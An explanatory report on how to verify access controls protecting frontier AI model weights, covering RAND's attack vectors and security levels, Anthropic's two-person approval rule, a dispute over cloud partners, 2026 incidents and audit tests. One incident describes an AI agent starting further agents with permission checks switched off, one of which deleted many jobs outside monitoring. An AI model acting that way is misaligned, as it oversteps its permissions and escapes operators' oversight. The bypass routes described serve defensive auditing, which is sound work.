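# Verifying access controls on frontier model weights

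## Model weights, the ways to reach them, and what it means to verify a lock

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has billions of them, stored in ordinary files. Anyone with a copy of the files and suitable hardware can run the model, even without the developer's consent. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, therefore restrict who can read the weights.

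Checking those restrictions is a different job from setting them up. A company may have passwords, approvals and locked rooms without knowing whether some forgotten route bypasses them. AI developers publish little about how they check, so much of the best documented experience comes from auditors, the military, hospitals and the people who run the internet's domain name system.

### Why nobody can take a copy back

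In its 2024 study of weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American policy research organisation RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also gives an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for generating text with a finished model (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

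A company can change a stolen password, because a password works only while the company's system accepts it. Stolen weights keep working because they run on the thief's machines, where the developer can't monitor their use, ban accounts, switch the copy off, or find out how many further copies exist. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. By early 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The press reports behind that count concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

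### From the training cluster to the cloud partner

An access point is any route by which a person or program can read the weights or the keys that decrypt them. Following one model through its life shows roughly how many there are.

The weights first exist in the memory of the training cluster, a large group of linked machines. At intervals the training program writes a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights so far, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. A late checkpoint is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Engineers reach the cluster through user accounts. The training program has a service account, an identity for software with its own permissions. Administrators can start, stop and inspect everything from a console. RAND reports that hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the consoles of Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many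 machines, open to the internet without a password. Flaws in Ray, a software framework that many leading AI companies use, let attackers compromise models and read sensitive data.

The finished weights go from the cluster to storage, where the company encrypts them. The company must then guard both the file and the decryption key, and anyone who can get the key system to decrypt the file can read the weights as easily as someone who holds the key. Ordinary mistakes in setting permissions can expose stored data. In 2023, Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, through one access token that granted more access than its creator had intended.

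Attackers can also reach the weights through additional copies. A separate table of controls from RAND sensibly advises developers to back up their weights regularly, but every backup is another file to lock. Uber kept database backups in an environment less secure than its main one, and attackers broke into that environment. Researchers copy weights to another server for an experiment and forget to delete the copy. Old checkpoints remain after training, and the security team may not know about them. Even a discarded hard drive can hold a readable copy.

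Inference servers, the machines that answer users' questions, need the weights in usable form, so they fetch the file and decrypt it under a service account, with no human present. Anyone who can change the code that runs under that account can, in effect, read the weights too, even if they are not on the list of authorised readers. Customers have much more limited access, but researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, by sending ordinary queries. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

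Many of the machines that hold model weights belong to a company other than the developer. In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute its proprietary and unreleased weights outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. With such an arrangement, the access points also include the partner's administrators, its service accounts, and the technicians with physical access to the machines.

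Diagrams of the routes to model weights tend to omit "break glass" access, which some organisations give to a few people so they can bypass the normal controls for emergencies, legal requests or administration. It may include every relevant encryption key. RAND is particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses most of the other defences, and because some of the departments that hold it, such as legal, may be easier to attack.

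### RAND's attack list and the SL scale

*Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and a review of past attacks. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. A vector was included if there was evidence that it had been used, if several experts said it had been used in secret, or if most of those who commented on it thought it was new but likely.

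The study also introduced the Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, which grade a system by the attacker it can probably withstand. SL1 protects against amateurs, and SL2 against most opportunistic professionals. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, meaning people who already have legitimate access to the organisation's systems or premises. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

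The most useful category on the list for anyone who wants to verify a lock is bypassing the main security system altogether. It covers misconfigurations, extra copies with weaker protection, and alternative ways of logging in. Strengthening one of these routes does not protect the others, so a single neglected backup can undo an otherwise thorough system. The security researcher Mark Dowd, whom RAND quotes, said that for persistent attackers "the attack surface is the vulnerability", which makes finding a particular bug a detail.

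In the announcement of its study, RAND (2024) urged developers to centralise all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, authorise fewer people, and harden the interfaces through which those people work. It added that none of its priority measures was widely used and that all were feasible within a year. Centralising copies and authorising fewer people also make verification easier, since a checker has fewer systems to inspect and fewer people to account for. The study's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of authorised people. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

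RAND offers its security levels as guidance and says they are not a compliance regime. So without other evidence, a company's announcement that it meets SL3 is only its own assessment of itself.

### Having a control and checking it

Financial auditors have long worked with this gap, and their terms apply here too. American auditors follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), when they examine a listed company's controls over its financial reporting. The standard divides the work into two checks. A design check tests whether a control would work as specified if competent people with the right authority operated it. An operating check tests whether the control did work over a period.

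Multi-party authorisation, for example, requires at least *k* of *n* named people to approve an action. Two-party control is the case with one requester and one approver. Checking the design of such a rule means looking for ways around it, such as an engineer forcing a change through without approval, someone opening the files directly and skipping the tool that requests approvals, or one person using two accounts to approve their own request. RAND names the first two as bypasses that a developer must close.

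The operating check needs records, above all a key log, which records which account used which physical or cryptographic key, and when. This differs from keystroke recording, which captures what a person types, and session recording, which captures what happens on the screen. The checker can use the key log to list every decryption of the weights over three months, then look for the approvals required before each one. Even a perfect design can fail in operation, for instance because staff approve requests without reading them. A flawed design can also pass the check if nobody tried the unguarded route during those three months.

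The *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, includes a question that falls between the two, whether the organisation implemented the control correctly. Many failures are of this kind, where the policy is sound but the engineer who set up the server missed a setting.

Under the PCAOB's auditing standard, a control can count as effective even if it sometimes fails, because the auditor is looking for weaknesses that could let a material error into the accounts, and a company can correct its accounts afterwards. Unauthorised copying of model weights is irreversible, so a checker of weight security should tolerate far fewer exceptions than an auditor would, and should want an explanation for each.

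### What counts as evidence

PCAOB ranks tests by how much evidence they usually produce, from least to most: asking people, observing them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking people is never enough on its own. NIST groups assessment methods into examining, interviewing and testing. A rough ranking of tests for access to weights, from weakest to strongest, follows.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
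|---|---|---|
| Policy document | What the company intends | Perhaps nobody carried it out |
| Interview | What staff believe happens | Staff cannot report a route they have never heard of |
| Configuration file | What one system allows under its present settings | Another copy may sit under other settings |
| Log | Who used a route, over months | It omits routes that keep no record, and an administrator may be able to edit it |
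| Live attempt that should be refused | That a route refused a given account on a given day | Other accounts and other routes remain untested |
| Proof | That no request of a stated kind can succeed | It covers only the rules that someone wrote into the mathematical model |

The policy document ranks lowest as evidence because a policy exists whether or not anyone follows it. Auditors do rank inspecting documents above interviews, but they mostly mean records that a control produces when it operates, such as a signed approval.

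The order is less strict further up the table. A proof about storage permissions is stronger evidence than a thousand refused attempts on the same storage system because it covers every possible request, but it provides no evidence about a backup left out of the proof's model. Only a log covers a past period, so it is hard to replace in an operating check. Longer periods give more evidence, and PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

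Testing a live system can reveal failures even when its design is good. Operators of many classified networks, which are supposed to have no connection to the internet, run automatic tests to see whether data can get out. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on such networks about 300 times a year. The figure comes from one unnamed person, but the policy documents for those networks presumably all described them as isolated.

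### Twelve readers

Suppose a company says that only twelve people can read its weights. As evidence it shows the permission page of its storage system, with twelve entries. That is a configuration file for one location. Before believing the claim, a checker would have to establish:

- What "read" covers. Running approved code against the weights, opening the files and making copies are different powers, and RAND's SL3 benchmark sets a separate limit on people for each of several such powers.
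- The complete inventory of copies, with checkpoints, backups, research copies and whatever the cloud partner holds. Compressed versions count, because a model can still perform decently at four bits per weight.
- Group memberships. An entry on the page may be a group, which may contain other groups, and somebody has the power to add members.
- Service accounts that can fetch or decrypt the weights, and the people who can log in as them or alter the code they run.
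- Emergency access and account recovery, including who can use the decryption keys outside the normal procedure.
- Administrators and technicians, at the company and at the cloud provider, who can grant themselves permission or reach the machines.

Auditors would call this a question of completeness. The claim is that only the twelve listed people can read the weights, so confirming that those twelve exist and have access is easy but does almost nothing to verify it. The checker has to start from the storage, keys and networks and work back to the people who have access, without using the company's list as a guide. Finding one more reader is enough to refute the claim, but the checker needs a complete inventory to accept it. The PCAOB notes the same asymmetry for controls in general.

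An access list can show far fewer people than can actually read the weights. Suppose a hypothetical list has twelve entries, of which eleven are individuals and one is a group of thirty. Another forty engineers can change the code on the inference servers, and two on-call administrators can give themselves any role. In total, 83 people can read the weights if they choose to, or fewer if some people are counted twice.

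If the checker counts twelve people with access, that number holds only for the day of the check. To say that only twelve people could read the weights over the last quarter, the checker also needs the history of changes to the groups and permissions. The key log for the same months would show whether anyone else used a key.

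## Anthropic's two-person approval for access to weights

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires a second person's approval before an employee can access its most heavily protected weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4, describes how this works. Anthropic's later descriptions of the rule are shorter.

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public document about the protections the company will have in place before it trains or releases a dangerous model. Unlike RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insiders, ASL-3 does not cover insiders who can request the weights.

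### A request, step by step

An employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key and gives a justification. A second person must authorise the request when she makes it. Her permission expires automatically after a limited period. Software enforces each of these steps.

The security key protects against stolen passwords. Anthropic's keys work only with specific web domains, so an attacker can't log in to the real site with what an employee enters on a fake login page. The key helps much less if malware is already running on a logged-in employee's laptop, and it doesn't stop an employee from misusing their own key.

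The approver can compare the justification with what they know of their colleague's work. A specific justification could also help someone examining the key log months later. They could check "copying checkpoint 40 to the evaluation cluster" against what the account then did, whereas "debugging" is hard to refute. Anthropic doesn't publish its standard for an adequate justification.

Anthropic's system replaces standing access, which an engineer might get once on joining a team and keep for years, with access that is approved at each request and expires automatically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 engineers have standing access. That is 100 × 168 = 16,800 account-hours of access a week. If the same engineers instead make 30 requests a week between them and each permission lasts four hours, the total falls to 120. An attacker who hijacks a random account at a random moment is then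 140 times less likely to get one that can read the weights. The security team also has far fewer accounts with access to watch, which Anthropic claims as one of the system's benefits. Anthropic doesn't publish the length of a permission or the number of requests, so the real ratio could be much higher or lower.

A patient attacker who hijacks an engineer's account will stay on it and file his own request for the weights. Let *p* be the chance that he controls the account and *q* the chance that a colleague then approves his request. He gets the weights with probability *pq*. If colleagues approve nine in ten plausible requests, a *p* of 1% gives a *pq* of 0.9%, which is hardly better than having no approver. The risk would fall to 0.01% if he also had to break into the colleague's account, with the same 1% chance of success, but he only needs the colleague to approve the request.

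A company could measure *q* by sending its approvers false requests and counting the refusals. Anthropic's public descriptions of the control do not include such a figure. Anthropic claims only that the control makes the compromise of one account "less likely to result in exposure to model weights".

The rule applies to "any employee needing access". Inference servers fetch weights without an employee's request, so code review has to take the place of an approver there. For the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews on some changes, cryptographic signatures on every change, and a named team to own each critical part. Claude helps review routine changes. The same reviews presumably protect the approval software, which an attacker could otherwise edit to remove the requirement for a second person.

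### Hourly logins, approved laptops and refused networks

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on the company's weights, including two-party control. Several of the others matter mainly when an attacker has already got past the login. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a risk assessment of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, repeats the list almost word for word.

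Suppose malware on an engineer's laptop steals a session token, the string of characters that keeps her logged in. If the attacker uses the token from his own computer, Anthropic's systems block operations on sensitive resources because the request comes from outside approved network locations. He also can't log in from that computer, because only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can authenticate to systems that contain weights. Privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour, which limits how long any stolen credential works.

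An attacker can still try to work through the engineer's laptop, which is an approved device and may be on an approved network. He would need malware that runs on it, but Anthropic allows only pre-approved software to run on employee devices. If he gets around that restriction, he still needs a second employee to approve his request.

The remaining controls limit how far someone can move before reaching the weights, or apply after they have reached them. Anthropic divides its network into segments by sensitivity, limits how fast data can leave the sensitive ones, and collects logs centrally so that software can look for anomalies. It also uses the cloud providers' own policy settings to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter. These settings can prevent the research copies and backups that people forget about, but only those made after Anthropic switched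 the settings on, and only on systems where the policy applies. In April the company added that it runs automatic tests, where appropriate, to catch new infrastructure code that breaks a security rule.

If the attacker is the engineer herself, most of the ten controls do little to stop her. She has the approved laptop and the security key, works on an approved network, and can log in again every hour for as long as she likes. She also knows which justifications her colleagues accept. The approver, the egress limit, and whoever reads the logs might still stop her.

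AI models have become another kind of user. In April Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but that the company occasionally gave it relatively sensitive internal access, which raised the risk of exposing sensitive data. Anthropic redacted roughly the next sentence. A rule written for employees doesn't specify what happens when an employee gets a permission and an AI agent does the work under her account. Her approver may have judged her reasons carefully without knowing the agent's instructions.

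### Exceptions, bypasses and missing text

In its 2025 description of the safeguards, Anthropic listed work it still had to do, beginning with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". In security, an exception usually means an approved departure from a control, such as for an old system that can't use the new login, and a bypass means a way around a control. Anthropic didn't say how many exceptions or bypasses it had, or whether any involved two-party control, but it said it wanted better metrics on how quickly it resolved exceptions.

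Exceptions are normal in a company that has just introduced more than 100 controls, and admitting to them counts in Anthropic's favour. But a checker would ask to see them first, because a single exempt copy can make the rule ineffective. The February and April 2026 lists don't give a count of exceptions either.

Anthropic redacted part of its description of two-party control and gave two different reasons. It cited public safety considerations in a footnote to the February report, but cited the protection of intellectual property in the footnote to the same control in the April update. The company may have cut different sentences from the two documents, or it may have changed only the stated reason. In both documents, two-party control is the only one of the ten controls with such a footnote.

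Anthropic's next risk report, in August, contained more redactions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic again listed ten controls and redacted caveats on six of them, without identifying the six.

A sensible reason to withhold this kind of text is that a published list of weaknesses would help a thief. But a reader who knows that six of the ten controls have caveats, and not which six, has to discount all ten. To address this, Anthropic lets other people read the full version. For the April document, these were its internal Stress-Testing Team, its technical employees more broadly and some external reviewers. The company said it would ask the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

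### The employees whom ASL-3 leaves out

Version 2.2 of the RSP distinguishes basic insiders from sophisticated ones. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. Anthropic promises robust controls against basic insiders but puts sophisticated insiders out of scope for ASL-3.

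Under the security standard's definition, an insider who can request time-limited access is "sophisticated", regardless of skill. A new researcher with poor security habits qualifies as soon as he can submit a request, while a brilliant hacker in the finance department who has no right to request access is a basic insider. Because two-party control is the procedure for requesting time-limited access, everyone entitled to begin it belongs to the group that the standard excludes.

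Anthropic claims that its protections as a whole would hold against outsiders who take over accounts and employees who have no right to ask for the weights. It doesn't claim that they would hold against a dishonest researcher who does have that right, though two-party control may stop him because his colleague may refuse to approve the request.

Anthropic added the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it first released a model under ASL-3. It repeated the exclusion in both 2026 documents, saying that defending against such insiders, and against state attackers with novel methods, needed more security investment than it had yet made. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it said that no frontier developer met that bar.

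The choice is defensible. ASL-3 exists mainly because of the fear that a model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and a lone terrorist usually has no contact on the pre-training team. Protecting a company against its most trusted engineers is also expensive and slows down everyone's work.

The boundary is less clear than that defence suggests, though, because organised criminals are in scope and Anthropic's list of attack methods for the 2025 safeguards includes coercing employees to assist. A criminal group that wanted the weights would have good reason to threaten a researcher who can request access. The group is in scope but the researcher isn't, and Anthropic doesn't say which of the two determines whether the attack is in scope.

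### The dispute over staff at cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres and offer it to their own customers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this arrangement breaks the company's security commitments. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two earlier, and he published it on the day Microsoft became a host.

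1. The RSP commits Anthropic to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each field such a team, and none of the policy's exclusions fits them.
3. Claude is available in many of these companies' ordinary cloud regions, so copies of the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
4. With a senior executive's backing, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to those machines. It might alter the access logs, or divert a new copy of the model to a different machine.
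5. A competent team with physical access could extract the weights from a machine without much difficulty.

A technician who dumps a server's memory bypasses two-party control, because they never submit a request that anyone at Anthropic could refuse.

The second step needs the most defence because the RSP has two exclusions that might apply. One covers about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop novel attacks using zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the software's maker. Habryka replied that a company doesn't need such a flaw to open its own servers, and that a list that included Amazon and Google would soon exceed ten. The other exclusion covers sophisticated insiders, and Habryka took "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic.

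For the fifth step he cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, the use of hardware protections to keep a model secret from the owner of the machine. Most of the measures in the paper were not standard in data centres, so he inferred that Anthropic's hosts didn't fully have them. This is the weakest part of the case. A paper recommending a protection is some evidence that the protection is rare, but it doesn't show what a particular server contains.

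Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, joined the forum to reply. He said that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including cloud environments, and that it had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. He couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with an executive's help. Clinton answered in a short email that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

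The public reply suggests that the cloud copies of the weights have the same protection as any other copy, while the email suggests that the promise does not cover this particular attacker. Both can be true, but only the first would reassure someone who wanted to know whether the weights were safe in a partner's data centre.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, defended the exclusion in the comments. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whichever company they work for, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams dedicated to stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. At these levels, he was concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists.

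Habryka thought this reading of "insider" was too broad. The excluded group would number 50 to 100 people on his reading of the RSP, and perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's. He added that if partners' executives count as insiders, Anthropic could give unencrypted weights to the head of a competing company, ask him not to use them, and still comply with its policy. Karnofsky answered that he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights, and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders in the group. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is much broader than authorised access to the weights themselves.

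Habryka's reading fits the policy's wording better. The policy ties its definitions of insider risk to "internal employees" and covers partners' environments under a separate heading. Habryka conceded that Anthropic's reading was "not wholly inconsistent", and Karnofsky, though unconvinced that his own reading was the odd one, said he would push for clearer text in the next version. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders as "insiders who have persistent access or can request time-limited access" to the relevant systems, which leaves unclear whether a technician at Amazon counts as an insider.

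The argument is weaker on whether the weights are actually exposed. Later in the thread, Karnofsky gave his impression that Anthropic was highly protected against partner staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. He added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. If he is right, the technician is in scope after all and some safeguard stops her from reading the memory. Knowing what that safeguard is would settle most of the dispute, but Anthropic hasn't published it. The 2025 document requires partners to have "equivalent security controls", including insider-threat protections, audit logs and approval controls for model deployments, but it doesn't say how Anthropic confirms that they have them.

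Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and complained mainly that the company wasn't doing something it had promised in its policy. By August 2026 Anthropic itself was saying that weights would become harder to protect, partly because computing capacity was growing across providers "at uneven security maturity", as ai.rud.is paraphrased it.

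### An API key that worked for weeks

Anthropic's second risk report under the new version of its policy, published on 14 August 2026, covered events up to 15 July and disclosed several failures of access control. As far as the company knows, nobody copied weights in any of them, but these failures are the best public evidence of how its controls work in practice.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Data-labelling vendors employ people to rate and write examples for AI training, and an API key is a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The contractors used the key to run models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks. For roughly two of those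 weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the access route the same day.

In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a press report that a group was using Mythos Preview without permission, and that Anthropic was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's environment. This is probably the same incident, given the month, model and vendor, but neither account confirms it.

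The contractors could use the model but did not have its weights. They sent questions to Anthropic's servers, which ran the model and returned answers. Once Anthropic learned of the key, it could stop them from using the model by cutting off their access. If they had copied the weights, the 90 minutes would have made no difference, because they could have kept running the model on other servers.

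So the incident didn't test two-party control, which guards the weight files. Controls on the weights and controls on who can use the model can fail independently, though they overlap a little. Someone with enough use of a model can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation, and so copy some of its ability without obtaining the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report counted a distillation attack as successful only if it involved roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produced a real gain in a high-risk skill. The company also expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as it closes such routes.

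In a longer failure on the same Anthropic human feedback platforms, the biological filters blocked nothing from May 2025 until April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors, produced some 133 million exchanges on the platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have caught.

Because of that second effect, a checker who looked for recorded violations during those eleven months would have found none, and could easily have concluded that none had occurred. Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations, and The Next Web reports that it found 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, a check that was possible only because the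 transcripts had survived. If the software that enforces two-party control also writes the only record of who opened the weights, one wrong setting could disable both the control and the record.

Anthropic published its February risk report while this gap was open. It now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". This is the completeness problem again. Anthropic was looking for risks and had good reasons to find them, but nobody had put the platforms on the list of places to check. Anthropic reasonably concluded that other, similar problems it doesn't know about are more likely than it had thought.

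The third case involved AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. An employee gave one an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because people noticed the deletion. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. According to ai.rud.is, the company now has controls that would very likely have prevented the permission checks from being switched off, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees and all use on sensitive clusters.

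An agent that quietly read files would have left no missing jobs for anyone to notice. Whether those sensitive resources included weights isn't public.

### What an outsider can check

Auditors would class nearly everything Anthropic has published about two-party control as policy documentation. Outsiders can compare versions of these documents to see the insider exclusion and the changing reasons for the redactions, but they can't test whether the system stops one person from accessing the weights alone.

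| Question | What Anthropic has published | What a checker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Must a second person approve? | Yes, for any employee who needs access to weights | A live attempt by one employee alone |
| Who may approve? | "A second party", later "a second employee" | The list of approvers, and whether close teammates can approve each other |
| When does permission end? | Automatically, after a limited period | The period, and records of permissions that lapsed |
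| What falls outside the rule? | In 2025, that its controls had exceptions and bypasses | Each exception, its age, and the copies of the weights it affects |
| Do cloud partners comply? | Partners must have equivalent controls | The partners' logs, and proof of who can reach the machines |
| Did the rule work last quarter? | No results for this control | The key log, matched against approvals |

Certificates fill some of the gap. Anthropic holds several, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period. The 2025 description doesn't say whether the auditor tested the approval process for weights. It does say that outside auditors examined the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. The usefulness of that review is a good argument for also testing whether the controls work in practice.

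The admissions in the August report deserve more trust than the list of controls, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, but they don't show what Anthropic left out. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured, presuming that the company wasn't silently omitting the worst. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the report but hadn't. Anthropic did publish a review by one of its own Claude models, which included an objection to the complete redaction of one incident.

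Publishing more also makes a company easier to criticise, so the length of this list of gaps is a poor guide to how Anthropic compares with its competitors. The Next Web writes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but that is a journalist's judgement about disclosed failures. It doesn't show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI requires a second approver for access to weights. OpenAI said in 2023 that it kept its unreleased weights between itself and Microsoft, but that statement doesn't establish who at either company can read them or who must approve access first.

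## Two written standards for weight security, SL3 and SL5

Anthropic wrote the security rules it promises to follow and decides what they mean when someone like Habryka disputes them. A standard from outside the company gives a checker a firmer basis for testing. In 2026 two groups published such standards for model weights, each named after a level on RAND's scale.

### Who wrote them, and against whom

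RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, contains 262 controls, or individual security requirements, meant to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND thinks a company could introduce the controls in stages within six to twelve months. Its Center on AI, Security, and Technology did the work on its own initiative, funded by RAND's income and philanthropic gifts.

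*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to protect against a much stronger attacker. This attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, with years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of a state's infrastructure. The paper's main example of a company that would need such protection is one close to fully automating its own AI research.

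The writers belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, which also runs a technical group of about 100 people from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The people they thank include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and Jason Clinton, who answered Habryka for Anthropic. Being thanked doesn't imply endorsement. But some of the people who would have to implement the standard helped shape it, which probably makes it more practical but also gives them a reason to resist requirements their employers couldn't meet.

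The first version of the SL5 standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026, has 43 controls, but it is incomplete, so the count doesn't make it less demanding than the SL3 standard. The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, so it began with buildings, chips and vetted staff, which take years to prepare. It plans to base the remaining controls on an existing US Defense Department baseline for classified systems.

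Both groups took their controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The catalogue has 1,014 active controls and enhancements in 20 families, according to the *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, a guide from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Companies that sell to the US government already know the catalogue, and so do their auditors.

RAND's 2024 study already covered access, approval and monitoring. It set limits on people's access for SL3, listed bypasses to close and recommended fewer, monitored systems. RAND's priorities that year also included insider threat programmes and attacks by hired outside testers. These measures matter more when the threat includes insiders, because an insider already has a password and a good reason to be logged in.

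The SL5 draft is stricter about people. It sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, and the top level, SenL-5, is for custodians of the weights. Only these custodians may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff one level down and visiting technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do. The company repeats its background checks on custodians every 13 months.

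The draft requires little logging. Apart from the record of escorted visitors, its main requirement is a tamper-evident log of checks on what software the AI chips are running. It includes no controls from NIST's audit family, which covers ordinary records of who did what. Thiergart and colleagues presumably left those to the baseline they plan to build on, since a company can add logging software in months. But a checker who had only the first 43 controls couldn't use them to demand a log of key use, and without that log, the checker could hardly show who decrypted the weights last quarter.

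### One control, with its blank filled in

Dual authorisation, AC-3(2), is the version of two-party control in NIST's catalogue. The label means the second enhancement of the third control in the access control (AC) family. The control requires an organisation to enforce dual authorisation for "privileged commands and/or other actions" that the organisation chooses.

Until someone lists the actions that require two people, a checker has nothing to test. A company that listed only the deletion of weights would comply with the control and still let any engineer copy them without a second person. Thiergart and colleagues don't supply the list either, though they advise companies to concentrate on protected models and the keys that decrypt them. They also require one of the two people to be a SenL-5 custodian whenever the action involves weights.

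They also call for technology to enforce the rule, through either an approval workflow or split knowledge. An approval workflow is software that waits for a second person's approval before it acts. Under split knowledge, each person holds part of a secret, and neither part works alone. A complete key usually exists somewhere behind a workflow, so a checker would look for administrators who can use it without going through the software. With split knowledge, the checker would need to know whether anyone ever held all the parts, most obviously when they were created.

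Suppose a company fills the blank with four actions: decrypting weights, copying them out of storage, exporting a decryption key, and changing the list of approvers. A checker can turn this into a test using SP 800-53A, NIST's companion catalogue of assessment procedures. The following example shows how examining, interviewing and testing might go.

*Examining* starts with the list of four actions, which omits restoring a backup even though a restored backup gives someone a readable copy. The checker then reads the approval software's settings and a sample of past approvals to see whether each included a custodian. She also counts how often the same two people approved each other's requests. NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder. If one pair had handled 80 of the last 100 requests, that would show the duty wasn't being rotated.

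*Interviewing* works best with questions about what happens when things go wrong. The checker might ask an administrator how he would get a model running again at three in the morning if no custodian answered the phone. If he describes an emergency account, the checker has found an access route that the documents omitted. The checker might separately ask a custodian when she last refused a request and why. Neither answer proves much, but both help the checker decide which controls to test.

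*Testing* a control means attempting access that it should block. The checker can use a decoy file in the same storage as the weights, under the same key and settings, so that a failed control doesn't expose a real model.

| Attempt on the decoy | Correct result | What the wrong result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A custodian asks for it and nobody approves | Refusal | The rule isn't in force |
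| One person asks from one account and approves from another | Refusal | The system counts accounts and not people |
| Two employees agree, but neither is a custodian | Refusal | The SL5 condition exists only on paper |
| Someone reuses an approval for a different file | Refusal | An approval opens more than the approver saw |
| An administrator opens it from the storage console, or restores a backup | Refusal | The rule protects the tool and not the data |
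| One administrator adds a friend to the list of approvers | Refusal | Anyone with that role can supply his own second person |
| A custodian and a colleague follow the procedure | Access, and an entry in the key log | The refusals may have come from a system that was simply broken |

The last attempt is easy to leave out, but it is needed because an offline storage system refuses everyone and would pass the first six.

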